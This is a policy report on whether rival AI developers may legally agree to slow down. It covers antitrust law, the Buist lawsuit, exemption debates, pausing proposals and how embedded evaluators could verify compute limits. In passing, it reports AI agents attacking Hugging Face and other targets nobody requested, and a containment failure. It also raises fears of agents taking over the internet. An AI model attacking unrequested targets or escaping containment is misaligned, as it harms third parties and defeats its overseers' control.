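The operators shared the consequences of an accident, because another Three Mile Island could have closed every reactor in the country. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* after this situation. The operators also had little to lose by helping one another, since most were local monopolies and could not win customers from each other by running their reactors less carefully. The industry's insurer took the ratings into account, so a bad rating was expensive.

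The NRC could also close a plant, and pressure from other companies was more effective once the regulator had acted. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a severe letter about its management, and the chief executive soon left.

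AI developers share some of the consequences of each other's mistakes. After the government froze Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI restricted its own. But they compete for the same customers, and while one developer waits weeks for a test result, its rivals can keep selling. They also have more to hide from visiting experts than nuclear plants do, since a rival's engineer could learn from watching how a model is trained. The nuclear institute could borrow people from other plants, but the authority would need its own staff or testers who do not work for a competitor.

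Insurance may be the easiest part to copy. An insurer could charge more to a developer without an accredited audit, or refuse to cover claims caused by a model that had not undergone its tests. If insurers were willing to cover such risks at all, this would give developers some financial reason to comply with the authority before Congress passed any law.

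## Late 2026: whether competitors may agree to slow down

The reported duties of the planned standards authority do not include controlling how fast developers improve their models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which their models gain new abilities so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

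Amodei had two reasons for favoring "pacing". He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that it was, rather than stopping training.

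Calling publicly for everyone to slow down is easier for rival developers than doing it, because each gains by moving ahead while the others wait, and an agreement to wait together may be illegal.

### Why each company releases

Suppose two companies, North and South, have each finished a powerful model. Each release earns the model's maker $4 billion and costs both companies $3 billion each in expected harm, such as from attacks on their own systems and from lawsuits.

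| | South holds back | South releases |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 0 each | North −3, South 1 |
| **North releases** | North 1, South −3 | −2 each |

Whatever South does, North does better by releasing. It gets 1 instead of 0 if South holds back, and −2 instead of −3 if South releases. The same is true for South, so both release and get −2, although both could have had 0 by holding back. A promise to hold back would help them both if kept, but each would still gain 1 by breaking it.

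Adding an outsider that always releases lowers the result for North and South by 3 each. Without a pact, they get −5 each. With a pact, they get −3 each, minus whatever they lose when customers switch to the outsider. The pact leaves them better off only if that loss is under 2 each. A loss of 1 would leave each at −4, while a loss of 2.5 would leave each at −5.5, worse than if both had released.

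How many customers North and South lose depends mainly on how far behind the outsider is and how long they pause. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a pause of a few weeks would probably lose them few customers, but a pause of two years would let the outsider pass them.

North and South might also hold back without promising anything. If they expect to face the same choice many times, a company that releases early gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round, because its rival stops waiting too. Anthropic's conditional promises to match its competitors' protections work somewhat like this. But this approach only works if each company can see what the other is doing.

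### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model for any reason, including a guess that a competitor will do the same, and courts generally allow such parallel behaviour. But the two companies are not allowed to agree to delay. A jury can infer an agreement from what companies said and did, even if they signed nothing.

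Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most other agreements case by case, weighing their effects under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

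A pause could fall into either group. If North and South agree that neither will release a model before March, a court might see a plain limit on output. If they agree to put every model through a shared test that takes a month, the delay is a side effect of useful testing, and a court would be more likely to weigh the agreement's benefits and harms.

Even then, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that stopped engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that judges applying the rule of reason must assess how an agreement affects competition and may not consider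 whether competition is bad for a particular industry, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition.

In the example, a court would therefore count the customers' loss from getting North's and South's models late, but it might not count the harm that the delay prevents, even though preventing that harm was the purpose of the pact.

Some safety agreements help competition. If developers publish results from the same test, a hospital can compare their models before buying one. A pause is much harder to describe as helping competition, since its purpose is to make companies compete less on speed.

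The car industry provides an uncomfortable precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American car makers of using a joint research programme to slow the development and installation of pollution controls. They settled that year and accepted a ban on such agreements. AI companies would be delaying a danger rather than a protection, but both cases involve competitors agreeing on how fast a technology should advance.

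### The lawsuit over the September statements

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses), and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

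The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had started working together some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead.

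The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself.

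The plaintiffs seem to have a weaker case that the companies agreed to slow down than that such an agreement would be illegal. The statement "Dario is right" sets no date or limit, and a company can share an opinion without promising to act on it. Lehane's confirmation is better evidence that the companies coordinated, but working on common safety standards is different from agreeing to hold products back. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, which makes it harder to show that subscribers got a slower service. The suit may still make the companies' lawyers more cautious about ordinary safety meetings.

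### Protections for joint work

Congress has protected some kinds of cooperation. A 1984 law, later extended to joint production, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Companies that notify the government of their venture also pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. The law would cover North and South if they set up a laboratory to study jailbreaks. It generally does not cover agreements that restrict each company's research outside the venture, so it would not cover a pause.

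A 2004 law gives similar protection to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced, but not to the companies that take part. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt a maker of steel electrical conduit from antitrust liability after it had packed a standards meeting with its own recruits to vote down plastic conduit. The founders of the planned AI authority would run the same risk of liability if they wrote a rule that only their own models could meet.

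The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. The exemption would clearly cover the network addresses an attacker used. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a virus, because the jailbreak defeats the model's refusals but does not break into a computer.

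This exemption has also become unreliable. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November until January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. A company relying on it after that date has to check whether Congress has renewed it again. If it has lapsed, companies can still cite a 2014 statement in which the antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

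For anything else, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Neither stops private plaintiffs like those in the *Buist* case from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims, as the government did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials would have to supervise the companies' meetings, and the President would first have to decide that national defence required the agreement.

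Competitors may also lobby together. North and South can jointly ask Congress to make every developer wait, even if they hope to benefit. If Congress passes such a law, they can obey it without making any agreement of their own.

European law is similar in outline but gives companies less assurance in advance. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies have had to judge this for themselves since the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. According to Constantin, the only soft safe harbour the European Commission has since written for competitors' standards covers sustainability. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance doesn't bind courts. In 2021 the Commission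 fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

### From threat data to an agreed pause

The table ranks five things that rival developers might do together, with the legally safest first.

| Joint act | Legal risk in the United States | What would raise or lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Share threat data | Low | Lower if the 2015 law is in force; higher if the data reveals prices or product plans |
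| Develop common tests | Low | Higher if the founders design a test that rivals cannot pass for reasons unrelated to safety |
| Set common capability thresholds | Moderate | Lower if each company decides how to respond; higher if all must withhold a model that crosses the line |
| Coordinate release dates | High | Lower if the dates follow from an outside test; higher if companies tell each other their plans |
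| Agree to pause | Highest | Much lower if a law requires the pause or the government formally sponsors it |

The risk is higher when an agreement covers what companies sell than when it covers only what they know. Thresholds fall in between because companies can use the same definition to compare results or to restrict sales. If North and South agree that "significant" help means that 30% of novices succeed on a test network, their results become comparable. If they also promise to withhold any model that passes that threshold, they have agreed on what customers can buy.

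The benefits increase in the same order, which is why the companies care about the law. Sharing threat data does not change the payoffs in the first table, but an enforceable pause would raise the payoffs for North and South from −2 to 0.

The Frontier Model Forum's work is mostly in the first two rows. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum warned that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine even this work. Meserole's request to Congress the following month for clearer antitrust and export-control guidance was modest. The agencies could meet most of it by publishing examples showing, for instance, whether a company may tell rivals that its unreleased model can find zero-days. They had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less guidance than before.

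### The argument over an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them by permitting the talks, even if officials did not attend. The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As that headline suggests, the administration thought the companies wanted protection from competitors.

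The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He questioned why companies that wanted more safety regulation also wanted permission to agree on limits among themselves. He has a point, because a law that slowed every developer would not require an antitrust exemption. The companies could answer that Congress may take years to pass such a law and that Amodei expected serious danger within a year.

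Other critics think the request would serve the companies even if their fears are real. Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A company in front loses less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Amodei himself said one benefit was that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

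Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the views of experts from across the political spectrum without naming who said what. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that kept competitors out. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned that if agencies gave up some competition for the sake of safety, they would soon have to do the same for other political goals. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

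Agency guidance would probably be enough for threat data, tests and threshold definitions. It would not be enough for a pause, because an agency cannot overrule the Supreme Court or stop private lawsuits. If a pause is worth having, Congress has a good reason to order it openly, because under a private pact the companies that profit from the models would decide how long customers wait and which safety problems justify the delay.

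### Proposals for slowing together

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work as well. All the developers study the problem, and each resumes when it has adequate safeguards.

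They described four versions. In the first, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause. In the third, they all use one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, a law requires the tests and the pause. The second and third versions carry the most antitrust risk because they depend on a promise between competitors. The first is legally safer, but North and South would each still be better off ignoring the pressure.

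The scheme also has a practical weakness, because a company must tell its rivals that it has built something dangerous and then stop. The rivals may suspect a trick to slow them down, or, if they believe the report, they learn that the ability is achievable.

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks that would have achieved little, because models could not yet deceive people or carry out attacks well enough for researchers to learn how to prevent such behavior. He argues that researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

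His plan has three steps. First, each company admits outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some forms of the second step would be "legally challenging".

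By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. This approach would fit antitrust law better than a waiver, because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a pact. It also answers Ferguson's objection.

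Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without really arguing for it. The complaint matters because the right speed depends on how hard it is to build AI safely. A moderate speed limit might be enough if safety researchers need one more year, but slowing down only postpones the problem if they don't know how to control much stronger models at all.

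Companies had made little public progress towards an actual limit. Stan reports that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and OpenAI did pause some training that month after a containment failure. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the White House accord of 29 September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the profit motive as an obstacle, along with the White House's fear of losing ground to China. Anthropic was then preparing to go public.

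### Checking that everyone has slowed down

North will keep a promise to wait only if it can tell whether South is keeping its own. Releases are easy to see, but training and the internal use of a finished model are hard to detect. If the two agreed only on release dates, South could keep its promise and still use its new model to build the next one, which is the kind of progress that worries Amodei most.

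Suppose instead that they agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. South has 100,000 chips, each doing about 10^15 useful operations a second, or 10^20 together. It could reach the limit in a million seconds, just under 12 days, so an inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run.

Someone who worked there every day would have a better chance. They could compare the company's records of training jobs with its electricity use, ask why 60,000 chips were busy over a weekend, and talk to the engineers. This is roughly what Amodei means by embedded evaluators. METR or a similar organisation would have continuing, employee-like access, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. In Anthropic's version, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish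 what they find. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Evaluators could also solve a legal problem. If North and South showed each other their training schedules, they would be exchanging the plans that antitrust authorities worry about. An evaluator could instead look at both schedules and report only whether each company had stayed within the limit.

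Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. That is probably why he wants governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment.

Some kinds of progress would be hard for even a good evaluator to measure. A researcher might find a method that halves the computation a model needs, and AI agents might test thousands of such ideas in small experiments that look like ordinary work. A limit on large training runs would not cover either case. A limit on how much research AI may do by itself would address the concern more directly, but evaluators could enforce it only if they could measure that research, and Anthropic has already had trouble defining in its own policy when AI has doubled the speed of progress.

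### Export controls and trade secrets

Even where antitrust law allows companies to share findings, export controls may prohibit it. American rules restrict the transfer of some technology to foreigners, and showing it to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The rules generally exempt published information, but developers should not publish their most dangerous findings, and sharing them confidentially does not qualify for the exemption.

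The rules on hacking tools also exempt the disclosure of a software flaw to people who can fix it. If North finds a flaw in South's servers, it can probably report it to South's engineers in London. It is less clear that North can send them a jailbreak for its own model along with the working attack code the model produced. A company that guesses wrong risks heavy penalties, so its lawyers may advise it to send nothing. Companies had reason to take such advice seriously after the June order that froze Anthropic's models overnight.

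Trade secrets limit sharing in a different way, since companies usually choose whether to reveal them. A company keeps legal protection for a trade secret only if it takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a confidentiality agreement normally meets that requirement. Secrecy is harder to protect when evaluators have a right to publish, because the evidence that a company broke a limit may include details of how it trains its models. Evaluators could publish the conclusion and show the evidence only to a regulator.

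These limits are most severe if the outsider in the example is Chinese. American developers could hardly give it their safety methods or let its staff inspect their data centres. A basic agreement on pace might still be possible, because each side would have to disclose how much it was training but not how. Governments would have to negotiate it, and they have made only a small start. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
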